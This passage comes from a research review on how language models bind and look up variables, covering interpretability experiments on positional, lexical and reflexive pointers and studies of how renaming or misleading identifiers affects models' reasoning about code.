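A programmer would recognize a pointer to a pointer. The model has to look up the ID before it can look up the drink.

To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues paired each story with a counterfactual that reverses the order of the characters and containers and introduces new drinks:

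| | First sentence | Second sentence | Answer about Carla's cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob, jar, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | coffee |
| Counterfactual | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, jar, another drink | tea |

They took the vector at the last token of the counterfactual run and put it into the original run. If the vector already held the answer, the model should say tea. If it held the name Carla, the answer should stay coffee, because both questions are about Carla. If it held "first drink", the model should say beer, which is the wrong answer to both inputs and doesn't occur in the counterfactual story.

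The researchers ran 80 such cases and repeated the swap at every layer. Swapping at any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to beer, and swapping after layer 56 changed it to tea in all 80 cases. The model must therefore exchange the pointer for the word between layers 52 and 56. Swapping only a small learned subspace had the same effects as swapping the whole vector. The model had answered all 80 stories correctly before the swap, so the test shows how it finds a right answer but doesn't measure its accuracy.

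In another test, Prakash and colleagues moved the address, using a counterfactual story with the same drinks but the two sentences reversed. They replaced the vector at "beer" with the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". This kept the words the same but swapped their ordering IDs. Between layers 33 and 38, the replacement made the model answer beer instead of coffee.

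Some stories also state that one character can observe the other, which requires a further lookback. The researchers could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink by patching the sentence about who sees whom in layers 10 to 23, or by patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to patch both places to change the answer. A lookup should behave this way while the two copies, the pointer and the address, are in different places, because changing only one leaves them mismatched.

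### Three pointers at once

With two characters, an ordering ID only has to distinguish first from second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups of bound words and found that order is only one of three ways in which models retrieve an answer. They demonstrate all three with a pair of four-line lists:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
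| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

As before, the researchers copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model would retrieve the answer. Each kind of pointer then leads to a different word in the original list:

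- A *positional* pointer says "second pair", because Ann was in the second pair of the counterfactual. In the original, it leads to jam.
- A *lexical* pointer says "the pair with Ann" and leads to ale.
- A *reflexive* pointer refers directly to the answer word, here pie, and finds it wherever it now stands.

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer tea.

A model sometimes needs the reflexive pointer because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, which comes later. Given the question "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot search for a name labeled "tea". It can instead copy a reference to Tim forward to "tea", retrieve that reference there when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to the name.

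To confirm that this pointer is different from the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to. The same patch one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model output "cod".

In a further test, the researchers blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and to the token after that occurrence. Accuracy on questions that need the reflexive pointer fell to 6%. On questions where the lexical pointer can work, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every listed entity. The question itself supplies the name that a lexical pointer needs.

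### What happens in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two of the ten tasks, and two models on all ten. The results were similar across models and tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were words from nearby groups, so the pointer seemed to mark only an approximate position there.

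Where position was unreliable, models relied on the other pointers instead. They relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical pointer when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle.

The patch deliberately makes the three pointers disagree, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all lead to the same word, so the 20% is not the model's accuracy. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two pointed to. An imprecise positional pointer and a precise name pointer can therefore produce a correct answer together.

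To describe how the pointers combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the answer word in each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. A bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of a single group. The positional term adds a bell curve N, centered on i_P, which also raises the scores of neighboring groups. The curve's width σ depends on i_P and is greatest when i_P is near the middle of the list. The weights of the lexical and reflexive terms also depend on the positions of the groups they point to.

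The researchers fitted these quantities to gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, on a task about musicians and their instruments. They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and held some combinations out for testing. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average. Position alone, without the bell curve, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Removing the lexical term lowered the score only to 0.94 when the answer came first in its group, but to 0.75 when the answer came last.

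In longer lists, the positional pointer is even weaker in the middle, and longer texts change the balance between the pointers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences that contain no bindings, such as "this is a known fact". The balance stayed nearly the same when the text became ten times as long. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical pointer had lost influence, and positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

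### An address that works in other texts

If "second" is a real address, it should mean the same thing in every text. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tests this by describing the last token's vector h, after a question q about a text C, as a sum:

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε

The term c_C depends only on the text, a_p is the address of the p-th fact, and ε is the remainder. Switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should add a₂ − a₁ to the vector, whatever the facts are. Zhou estimated this difference by averaging over many texts and added it to the vector for a question about a new text. For example, one list began with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth. The question was about Petra, but adding the difference should change the answer to amaranth.

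In lists of four facts, the added vector led to the intended fact 84.1% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. So the address is largely shared across texts in Qwen, but much less clearly so in Llama.

Adding a vector leaves the rest of the state in place, possibly including a lexical pointer to Petra that pulls the answer back to buckwheat. Zhou also replaced the whole state with one from another text, which removes any such pointer:

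| Intended fact selected, same set of prompts | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average vector | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| Replacing the whole state | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |

The improvement is consistent with the name remaining active, although an average vector may also be less exact than a whole state. But the replacement state comes from a text with different names, so any lexical or reflexive pointer in it has no match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words those pointers referred to, their models relied on position instead. Zhou's tests therefore isolate retrieval by order and cannot show that a model uses only order when it answers normally.

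The address seems to encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but appears in the second fact. In all three models, the state after a question about Carol was closer to the typical state for a second fact than to the typical state for a third fact in at least 96% of cases. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts led to the intended answer in 65.3% of such texts, while a vector chosen by the order of names never did.

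Zhou's geometry also suggests why positional pointers become less precise. In lists of up to eight facts, the first address stands apart from the rest, and later addresses are closer together. Suppose that the remainder ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that the model reads the fact with the nearest address. If the closest competing address is a distance d away, the chance of an error is at least the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/(2σ). This lower bound is 2.3% for d = 4σ and 16% for d = 2σ. Across the three models, an address's distance from its nearest neighbor explained 82% of the variation in how often the vectors reached it.

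The representation can be different early in training. After 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B represented questions by the person named, but by 42 billion tokens it had switched to order of mention.

### One name with several values

In a program, the same name can have one value inside a function and another outside it. Similarly, a story can describe a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, so a model must identify both the object and the setting that a question refers to.

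Steele and colleagues looked for a code that selects the setting. They call it a *router* and distinguish it from the *value slot*, which holds the color. They trained a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts switched the model's answer from one setting's color to the other's. They trained it on one kind of setting, such as "If things were different", then applied it unchanged to others, including beliefs and past events.

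Their transfer index is 0 if the trained subspace does no better on the new settings than a random one of the same size, and 1 if it works as well there as on the setting it was trained for. The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed, and some of their individual runs fell below it. But even the lowest score is far above what separate codes for paintings, beliefs and memories would produce.

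A patch that changes the value a model reports for a variable may leave the old value in its later calculations. In another experiment, the prompt gave an object's color and a sorting rule: blue and green things go to Anna, red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen, swapping a subspace trained on color questions always changed the reported color but never the recipient. Swapping another subspace, trained on the recipient, always changed the recipient and changed the reported color in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where swapping the color subspace changed the recipient about half the time.

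### Different circuits for the same task

If retrieval uses a mixture of pointers, the parts of a model that handle a short list might not be enough for a long one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared the parts used for short and long lists. They extracted a *circuit*, the 5% of connections between a model's components that contributed most to its answers, and disabled the other connections by replacing their activations with those from another prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit favors the correct answer over wrong ones as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than when all connections are disabled. A circuit can score above 1 if the connections outside it work against the correct answer.

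The prompts listed which object was in which box, then asked what one box contained. On lists of eight pairs, the circuit from two-pair lists scored 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the circuit from eight-pair lists scored 1.06. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were closer, at 0.79 and 0.92. The short-list circuit thus lost part of the behavior but did not break down. The reverse transfer worked well in both models, so the circuit for long lists seems to include most of what short lists need. (Qwen answered only 68% of the two-pair prompts correctly, compared with 98% of the five-pair ones, so its short-list circuit comes from a condition in which the model itself did poorly.)

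The answer's position made a bigger difference. On questions about the last of eight pairs, the Qwen circuit found on first-pair questions scored 0.27, while the circuit found on eighth-pair questions scored 0.93. The circuits changed gradually, with neighboring positions sharing more connections than distant ones. Evidently the model can compute or follow a positional pointer with partly different components at each end of the list, even though Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such pointers dominate at both ends.

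Different models also rely on different attention heads for the same sentences. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models with about 1 billion active parameters two facts of the form "X lives in Y" and asked where one of the people lives. In one test, Xu disabled the heads that attend to the previous token, which do the first half of the work in the hand-built lookup. In another, Xu disabled the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the right city:

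| Model | Normal accuracy | Without previous-token heads | Without five heads that attend to the right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | 43% | 86% |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | 47% | 52% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | 53% | 82% |

Previous-token heads matter a great deal in both OLMo models. In Pythia, however, disabling them lowered performance by 6 percentage points, about as much as disabling a few random heads.

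In the other Pythia result, the model did far better without five heads that seemed to retrieve the right city because they attended to it. These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city, and four of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was. Xu concludes that they interfere with the answer. Attention patterns can suggest where a lookup happens, but an intervention is needed to show whether a head contributes to it.

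### Are bindings stored in a form that reads as words?

How a model retrieves a binding is a separate question from how researchers can read that binding out of the model. Gurnee and colleagues identified a *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of the residual stream made up of directions that each promote a particular word. Reading these directions gives a list of the concepts active in the model. But the list can be much the same for "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor", so it may not show who treated whom.

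Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted on. Across three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the probes were about 98% accurate on the full residual stream at the end of the sentence. They were 57% to 59% accurate on the workspace alone, which was no better than on a random subspace of the same size and not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

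The 98% accuracy comes from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of words, such as doctor and nurse. When the researchers tested the probes on a pair left out of training, accuracy at that position fell below chance, so the probes had not found a single code for "the person acting" that applies regardless of the noun.

Removing the workspace caused damage specific to binding in only one of three models. In that model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while the model could still mostly recall other facts about the people. Removing a random subspace had almost no such effect. The workspace may therefore contribute to binding in at least one model, though a probe can barely read roles from it. That difficulty would make sense if models bind with codes such as ordering IDs, because a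 code for "second" need not promote any word.

### Is retrieval by order a shortcut?

Retrieval by order and the first-line rule both use position, but only retrieval by order depends on the query. To answer the question about Carla, the model has to find Carla in the story, determine her number, and use that number to fetch a drink. An ordinary computer also replaces a variable's name with a numbered location. In the tests by Prakash and colleagues and by Zhou, the same pointer fetched different contents from different texts, so the pointer was separable from the payload. On this view, retrieval by order is a form of dereferencing that uses order of mention as the address.

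It could also be called a shortcut. In the two-character stories, the second character always fills the second container with the second drink. A model could use the rule "if the character and container have the same number, answer with the drink of that number, and otherwise say unknown". This rule is always right unless the story says that one character can see the other, but it never uses the fact that Carla poured the coffee. Moving the address doesn't rule it out, because that intervention swapped the drinks' numbers along with those of the characters and containers. The network that Buzeta and colleagues trained on text used a similar rule to match colors with shapes.

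Zhou's sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol separates the two accounts better, because the third name goes with the second food. A model that only matched names to foods by number would search for a third food. The states of all three models followed the fact instead, which requires identifying the fact that Carol belongs to. But the causal evidence is strong only for Qwen. In Llama, the vectors for the order of facts rarely changed the answer in such texts.

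Unlike a computer's memory, a model sometimes confuses neighboring positions in a long list and returns a neighbor's value. This is better described as an imprecise lookup than as a shortcut, because the model still uses the query to find the value. The lexical pointer is closest to the textbook idea of dereferencing, since it searches for the name itself, and models appear to need it most where order is least precise.

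Using order to find a value is therefore legitimate in these texts, because each fact has a fixed position. It would be a shortcut in texts where position doesn't determine the value, which include many programs.

### From sentences to programs

Nearly all the tasks use simple sentences about people, boxes, food or drinks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues include one that uses Python dictionaries. Variables a and b each hold a person's name and country, and the model must give the country in b. Both models tested on this task showed the usual mixture of pointers, so the retrieval mechanisms extend to text that looks like code. But like the other nine tasks, this one only requires finding a listed value.

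A short program can demand more:

```
a=3
b=5
a=b
c=8
#a
```

The name a is on the left of both the first and the third line. To find its value by line order, a model would have to pick the third line as the more recent, find b there, and then look up b, which leads to the second line. The lists of Gur-Arieh and colleagues never repeat an entity, so they cannot show whether a positional or lexical pointer would select the latest assignment. The closest case is an experiment by Steele and colleagues in which an object has one color now and had another yesterday, but the text labels each color with its time.

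The binding tasks also contain no chains in which one name stands for another. The two lookbacks in Llama-3-70B show that a large model can use the result of one retrieval as the pointer for the next, at least when the first result is an internal code. Following names through a program is harder, and the pretrained models that Jin and colleagues tested did it reliably for only a few lines.

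## Does competence on code survive a change of variable names?

In ordinary code, names carry a lot of information about values. A variable called `total` usually holds a sum, and a function called `count_vowels` usually counts vowels, so a model could often guess correctly without following a single assignment. Consistent renaming removes or falsifies this information while the program's behavior stays the same. Here is one function with three sets of names:

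```
# original names
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total

# neutral names
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 in "aeiou":
            var1 += 1
    return var1

# misleading names
def longest_delay(flights):
    delay = 0
    for flight in flights:
        if flight in "aeiou":
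            delay += 1
    return delay
```

All three versions return 3 for "banana". A model that dereferences should predict 3 every time, so if accuracy falls after renaming, the new names caused the drop. Their meaning may be misleading the model, but they may also split into more tokens or be harder to tell apart. Renaming can also change what a few programs do, for instance those that look up a variable by its name at run time, so researchers have to exclude these programs or run the renamed versions to check them.

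Tests that change several things at once are harder to interpret. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) found that structural changes to code lowered the performance of 17 language models by more than 14 percentage points on average. But those changes combined renaming with reformatted expressions and inserted junk code, according to *TREAT* (2025).

### Predicting what a program returns

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, changed only the names. They asked models to predict the output of Python programs from two benchmarks: ClassEval, which contains classes like those in everyday software, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming contests. In a first comparison, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The paper doesn't identify the model or the type of renaming behind these figures, but its main experiment covers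 four models and four types:

- *Neutral* names are placeholders such as `var1` and `method1`.
- *Lookalike* names are long strings of nearly identical characters.
- *Unrelated* names come from another field, such as medicine.
- *Misleading* names suggest the wrong behavior, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds.

These are the results on LiveCodeBench, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Lookalike | Unrelated | Misleading |
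|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Misleading names lowered accuracy the least on average, although they should have lowered it the most if the models inferred values from the meanings of names. The drop was 3 points, compared with 7 for neutral names and 14 for lookalike names, which mean nothing but were the worst type for every model.

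A lookup mechanism could produce this pattern, because names with overlapping vectors partly match each other's assignments. Two long strings of nearly identical characters probably share many tokens, so a search for one may also return some of the other's value. The largest fall in the table may therefore come from interference in a real lookup rather than the loss of a shortcut. Le and colleagues don't test this explanation.

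The results on ClassEval are less consistent. Lookalike names again lowered scores the most on average, but mainly because DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% to 69.3%. GPT-4o did worst with neutral names, while Llama 4 did slightly better with neutral names than with the originals.

The samples are small because the researchers kept only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. On 96 programs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, although comparing the same programs before and after renaming is somewhat more precise. Llama 4's fall of 24 points is too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be.

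Memorization explains some of the loss. Both benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen a program together with its expected output. Le and colleagues wrote new inputs that lead to different outputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with lookalike names, and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Familiar names evidently helped these two models recall an answer that was wrong for the new input, which is a shortcut in the strict sense.

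DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, so recall cannot easily explain its 98.6% with neutral names. It must have traced variables through most of these programs, though the result doesn't show how much of this happened inside the network rather than in written steps. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites similar evidence from Ahmed and colleagues that older models trained to fill in masked code kept their predictive ability after renaming.

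### Describing what a program is for

Renaming hurt performance more when models had to summarize code. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o grade summaries from 0 to 100. For whole classes in ClassEval, the average score of the four models fell from 87 to 68. GPT-4o's own summaries fell the most, from 87.3 to 58.7. Given a class that implements Minesweeper, GPT-4o recognized the game from the original names, but after renaming it only described line by line how the code updates a grid.

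On LiveCodeBench the average fell by just 3 points. The original names in contest solutions carry little information, since their median length is two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval.

A lower score on summarizing code after variables are renamed is weak evidence about variable binding. Two functions may both multiply two numbers, one to compute an area and the other a price, and differ only in their names. After renaming, even someone who traced every value correctly couldn't tell which function computed which.

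It is even possible to describe a program well after its bindings are gone. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, separates the two by comparing consistent renaming with *scrambling*, which replaces each occurrence of a name independently. Scrambling the vowel counter might give this:

```
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var1:
        if var0 in "aeiou":
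            var2 += 1
    return var0
```

The function no longer works, because it doesn't return the variable that the loop should increase. But it still contains a loop, a list of vowels and an addition, so most programmers would guess that it once counted vowels.

Asjad's programs were C functions that a decompiler had reconstructed from compiled code, with placeholders for the lost names. Claude Sonnet 5 had to suggest descriptive names, which Asjad compared with those in the original source. Consistent renaming preserved all the links between occurrences of the same variable, whereas scrambling preserved only 28%, about as many as expected by chance. Yet scrambling changed the similarity between the suggested and original names by only 0.001, on a scale where identical names score 1. A model from another company gave the same result.

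The model may therefore have chosen its names mainly from the operations and the shape of the loops. The study used only 20 new functions and 25 textbook ones, and it could not detect effects below 0.056. This is a serious limit, because Claude's names beat a chance baseline by only 0.072 on the new functions. Even so, scrambling is a useful control for any task meant to measure variable tracking. If breaking the references makes no difference, the task probably doesn't require a model to follow them.

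### When names point to the wrong answer

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a framework called Face/Off to test whether misleading names merely confuse models or steer them toward a particular wrong answer. They replaced the names in each function with those from another function chosen at random. They then showed the model the renamed code and asked it to choose between two descriptions, one of what the code does and one of the function that supplied the names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

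| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did practically as well with neutral names as with the originals, so they could recognize what the code did without relying on the names. Misleading names still led them to choose the false description in more than a fifth of cases. When the models wrote their own summaries, misleading names also shifted the wording toward a description of the function the names came from, though it stayed closer to the correct description.

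Code completion showed a similar difference. The models saw a function's first line and part of its body, without a description of the task, and had to write the rest. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 passed the tests for 86.2% of functions with original names, 89.4% with neutral names, and 57.5% with misleading names. But part of a function rarely determines the rest, and a programmer completing it would also use its name to decide what it should do.

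In one of the paper's examples, a function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list and begins by storing the average in a variable called `mean`. Shen and colleagues swapped the names of the function and the variable, so the function became `mean` and the variable holding the average became `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5 completed the function by returning that variable. They suggest that the model inferred the variable's meaning from its new name. But a model that tracked the variable perfectly could also return it, because a function called `mean` should return the average.

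To test names where they aren't needed, the researchers added a control task. The model had to give the type of a variable, such as a number, a string or a list, and the surrounding code was enough to determine it. They renamed only that variable, in 317 cases:

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
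| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Replacing the original name did not change the results by a statistically significant amount in any case. Of the Face/Off tasks, this one is the most like dereferencing, because the answer follows from what the program assigns to the variable. The models largely ignored false names in it. However, the task is also easy, because most of the variables had simple types and all the other names in the code stayed the same.

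Warning a model that names may be wrong and asking it to replace them with neutral ones before answering improved several summaries, but not to the level reached with the original names. Fine-tuning smaller models on code with neutral names also improved performance on code with misleading names, but lowered it on ordinary code. CodeT5's summary score rose from 11.7 to 15.0 with misleading names and fell from 22.6 to 20.9 with the original names.

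The study appeared in September 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. It documents a weakness in those models and doesn't show how large the effect is in newer ones.

### The same programs given to students

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of functions under 15 lines long. Ten of the functions were in Python and ten in JavaScript. Each student answered 12 questions in 75 minutes and saw only one version of any function. Students could use paper and pencil but could not run code.

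*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then gave the same functions to seven small language models. The best was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning model | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| – Python only | 70% | 70.4% | 65.2% |
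| – JavaScript only | 58% | 58.0% | 38.4% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| – Python only | 37.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| – JavaScript only | 43.3% | 21.3% | 26.2% |

Neutral names made no difference to the model's score, while misleading names lowered it by 12 points. SmolLM3-3B, the second-best model, followed the same pattern with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The other five models never exceeded 24%, which is too low to tell much about the effect of names.

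Each of the model's percentages comes from 500 runs, but those runs repeat the same 20 functions with 21 different prompts. With the plainest prompt, the model solved 14 functions with original names, 13 with neutral names and 11 with misleading names. Most of the drop was in JavaScript, and failing completely on two of the ten JavaScript functions would be enough to cause it.

With neutral names, the students' accuracy rose 15 points in Python and fell 22 points in JavaScript, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses, and that removing them made students trace the code. Chance may also have contributed, since each language's figure is based on only 47 to 67 answers.

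The most experienced students seemed to do best with misleading names, answering 55.6% of questions correctly, compared with 40.5% with the original names. Le and colleagues take this to mean that experts reason from structure, and they note that no model showed this pattern. However, 55.6% is only 15 correct answers out of 27. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is weak evidence for any contrast between experts and models.

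The conditions also differed in their function names. Every function had a name like `myFunct` in the original and neutral versions, and only the misleading version gave it a meaningful, false name. That name may account for much of the drop in performance. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, changing the function's name worsened summaries the most, even though it appeared only about once per program.

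### Exchanging the names of built-in functions

In an earlier test, models did far worse. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, began each Python prompt with a line that exchanges two built-in functions:

```
len, print = print, len
```

From then on, `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. To display the length of x, a program now has to call `len(print(x))`. For each of 1,000 real functions from GitHub, the researchers gave each model the code that swaps the names, the function's first line and its description. They then compared the model's probabilities for the original body, which was now wrong, and a corrected body with the two names swapped.

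Every model gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. In several model families, including GPT-3, larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly. The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models, so they had them choose between the two complete programs. Anthropic's models were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the chat models were systematically following the names' usual meanings rather than guessing.

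This result is better evidence of a shortcut than a small drop in score after ordinary renaming, because the prompt contained everything needed to resolve the names. But it is a different test, because the exchange gives a familiar name a new value, which contradicts the many training examples in which `len` measures length. A model could look up ordinary variables but never look up `len`, because it has learned the meaning of `len` as a fixed fact.

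No published repeat of the test on later models appears to exist, so the zero score describes models from 2023 and before.

### Newer models

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) provides the closest evidence that newer models can override a wrong name. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript physics simulation in which some names contradicted the calculations, such as `attraction` for a repelling force. In readable code, Claude corrected the wrong names every time, apparently by checking the signs in the formulas and the fields of the objects.

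The result was different when Guzmán Lorenzo disguised the program's structure, encoded its names, and asked Claude to restore it. Claude recovered the wrong names and used them in all eight standard runs. But in 15 of 17 runs, its comments described the operations correctly, so a variable called `attraction` could sit beside a comment explaining that it was the strength of repulsion. Asking Claude to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation reduced the share of runs with wrong names from 100% to at most 20%.

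Claude had evidently worked out what the variable did and kept the name anyway, perhaps because it treated the task as restoring a source text. A wrong name in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the variable. The evidence covers only two programs, with one run for each readable version, and the author knew which names were false when grading the comments.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested newer models on much larger programs. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite worked as coding agents on altered copies of well-known software projects. The agents depended substantially on familiar features of the projects, and spent much more effort exploring the code and finding the right place to work when those features were missing. But an agent can be slow to find the right file in a large project and still follow variables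 correctly once it gets there.

### A lost clue or a lost binding?

Programmers choose names to inform the reader, so a model that ignored them would lose useful evidence. Shen and colleagues accept this and cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find errors and misleading ones gave them false first impressions. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, students took about 140 seconds per question with original names and roughly a minute longer with altered ones. When the names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, as one would expect if students had to resist a first guess.

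The objection is convincing for summaries and for unfinished functions, where names supply information that the code lacks. It is weaker for output prediction, because there the code alone determines the answer. Even so, a model that loses accuracy on output prediction may have lost only a useful check on its work. To show that it failed to track a binding, the wrong answers matter more than their number. A short program can separate the possibilities:

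```
numbers = [4, 9, 1]
smallest = sum(numbers)
average = max(numbers)
print(smallest)
```

The correct output is 14, and accuracy counts every other answer as equally wrong, even though the errors can have different causes. A model that answers 1 has followed the meaning of the name, and one that answers 9 has confused the two variables. An answer of 13 is probably an addition error unrelated to names.

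Average accuracy can also understate the effect of renaming. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two older, small models on code that describes hardware. Neutral names lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 1 point and raised that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points. Yet 10.2% of the first model's correct answers and 19.5% of the second's became wrong, which would not have happened if the models' answers depended only on the bindings.

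Adding redundant parentheses, with every name unchanged, turned 21.8% and 27.0% of the two models' correct answers into wrong ones, so names were not their main weakness. Both models were sensitive to the surface form of code in general, so errors on a renaming test can't be attributed to names without comparing the effects of other harmless edits.

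## Do models follow newly supplied meanings for familiar symbols?

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues exchanged the names `len` and `print` at the top of a prompt, the language models of 2023 still preferred code that used the old meanings. Programmers can redefine operators too. This Python class makes the plus sign subtract:

```
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
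        return X(self.v - other.v)

print((X(10) + X(3)).v)    # 7
```

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *PLSemanticsBench*, a benchmark that supplies the rules of a whole programming language in the prompt and then changes some of them. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 is titled *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, where "priors" means the associations a model learned in training.

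### A language defined in the prompt

The language is a small subset of C with integer variables, assignments, conditions and while loops, but no functions or arrays. The prompt contains the language's grammar and rules, along with a program, and the model has to give the final value of every variable. An answer counts as correct only if all the values are right.

One version of the rules uses *small-step operational semantics*, a notation that breaks execution into the smallest possible steps. It takes 78 rules to define the language, including these three, slightly simplified:

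```
look up a variable:   if σ(x) = v,       then  ⟨x, σ⟩ → v
add two numbers:      if v3 = v1 + v2,   then  ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
assign a value:       ⟨x = v, σ⟩ → σ[x ↦ v]
```

Here σ is the program's state, a table of every variable's current value. The lookup rule is dereferencing in formal notation, and the assignment rule is binding because it replaces the entry for x with v. A second version, written in a notation called K, defines the same language with about half as many rules.

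In the line `ans = (a + b)`, where a is 10 and b is 23, the lookup rule replaces a with 10 and b with 23. The addition rule then turns 10 + 23 into 33, and the assignment rule stores 33 as the value of ans.

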